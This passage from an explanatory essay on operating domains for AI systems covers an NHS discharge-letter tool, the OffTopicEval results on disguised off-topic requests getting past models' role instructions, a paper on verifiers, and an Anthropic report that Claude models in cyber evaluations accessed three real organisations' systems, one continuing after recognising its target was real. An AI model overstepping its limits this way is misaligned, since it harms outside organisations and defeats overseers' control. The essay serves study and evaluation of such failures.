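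An advisory group's concerns about the London tool also included loss of relevant information, according to Digital Health News. The Royal College of GPs wants an independent evaluation in varied clinical settings, including high-pressure ones, before a wider rollout. The tool has since gone live at a second London trust, according to EMJ's *NHS England Rolls Out AI Discharge Summary Tool*. The second trust may have different wards, patients and record-keeping habits, so evidence from the first may cover only part of the enlarged domain.

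### Whether a model keeps to its assigned purpose

Many applications do need a text box, and their developers often rely on written instructions to keep the model on topic. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works. They gave language models instructions for 21 narrow roles, such as a bank helper or a medical scheduler, then sent each model legitimate requests, plainly off-topic exam questions, and the same questions disguised as legitimate requests. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average of the two refusal rates. These are some of the English-language results, in percent.

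| Model | Legitimate requests accepted | Plain off-topic requests refused | Disguised off-topic requests refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |

The two highest-scoring models had opposite weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.1 accepted about one in 20 off-topic requests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused about one in 20 legitimate ones. Adding a reminder of the original instructions after each request raised Llama-3.3's score to 95.0. With the same reminder, Gemma-3 (27B) accepted only 37 percent of legitimate requests, down from 74 percent, so developers have to test such a fix on their own model.

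These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But exam questions are far from the assigned purpose, and a request just outside it could be harder to recognise. Lei and colleagues consider a high score necessary but not sufficient, and report another disguise that got past leading models. Where ordinary software can check a condition, as with the ward code, the developer does not have to depend on the model to enforce it.

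### Why a verifier's domain must come first

Developers can also attach a verifier, a program that checks the model's answers. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) examines what such a check guarantees. In one maths problem, the correct answer consisted of two values, 0 and 2, but the system proposed only 2. A verifier that substituted 2 into the problem passed the answer because 2 satisfies the condition, but it could not detect that 0 was missing. A verifier that computes the whole set of solutions and compares it with the answer would reject the incomplete answer.

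Such a verifier can guarantee that nothing is missing only for problems it can solve completely. Yin therefore requires its developers to declare an ODD beforehand, as a condition that a program can check from the input alone, such as "polynomial equations of degree ≤ 4 with real coefficients". "Whatever the solver happens to solve" would not qualify.

Defining a system's domain after the fact, as the set of cases it handled correctly, is circular. Suppose a verifier handles 700 of 1,000 problems correctly, and its developers then declare those 700 to be its domain. The verifier has a perfect record inside that domain, but so would one that handled only seven correctly and had its domain defined the same way. Nor can the developers use the domain to predict whether the verifier will handle a new problem correctly, because they can only learn whether the problem belongs to the domain by checking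 whether the verifier gets it right. A domain of this kind is the verifier's equivalent of the model scope.

Developers can still learn a domain from results, as Ryan and McDermid propose for autonomous systems. They avoid circular reasoning if they state the domain as a condition on inputs and then test it on new cases that could prove it wrong. For instance, if all 700 problems are equations of degree 4 or lower, they can declare that limit and test the system on new equations within it.

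Test cases just inside a verifier's declared limit are more informative than cases just outside it, because a single failure inside the limit refutes the claim. Yin suggests testing cases just outside the limit, which should break the guarantee. This seems too strict, because a verifier may work somewhat beyond its limit. For example, a solver declared only for degrees below 5 can easily handle x⁵ = 1.

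Yin's medical example uses the Alvarado score, an eight-input rule for suspected appendicitis, and its declared domain is records that contain all eight inputs. When a fictional case lacked some of them, the program calculated the range of possible scores. One case could have scored from 3 to 8, so the program did not support a diagnosis. Another could have scored from 7 to 9, and the program rated it high-risk because even the lowest possible score passed the threshold. The second case was still outside the declared domain because its record was incomplete. Yin could restate the domain as records with enough entries to determine the result, which a program can still check in advance.

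A verifier for the discharge letters could compare each draft with the hospital's medication list and reject any draft that omits a listed drug. This would catch every such omission if the record has a coded list and the program recognises the drug names. It would miss the blood thinner from the other hospital, which is not on the list. Yin likewise argues that questions about the open world, such as diagnosis, have no domain in which a verifier can guarantee completeness.

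The paper is a single-author preprint whose experiments used one family of models. In its maths test, the system with verification solved 13 to 16 of 20 problems, while the model alone solved all 20. The argument for declaring the domain first is a logical one, so it does not depend on those results.

### A declared condition that nobody had checked

An operating condition can also fail to hold even when it is specified. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found the incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left access open. Neither company had made sure that the isolation specified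 in the domain was in place. Anthropic says that validating all internet access paths beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. The false assumption does not fully explain the incidents, because by Anthropic's own account one model continued after recognising that its target was real.
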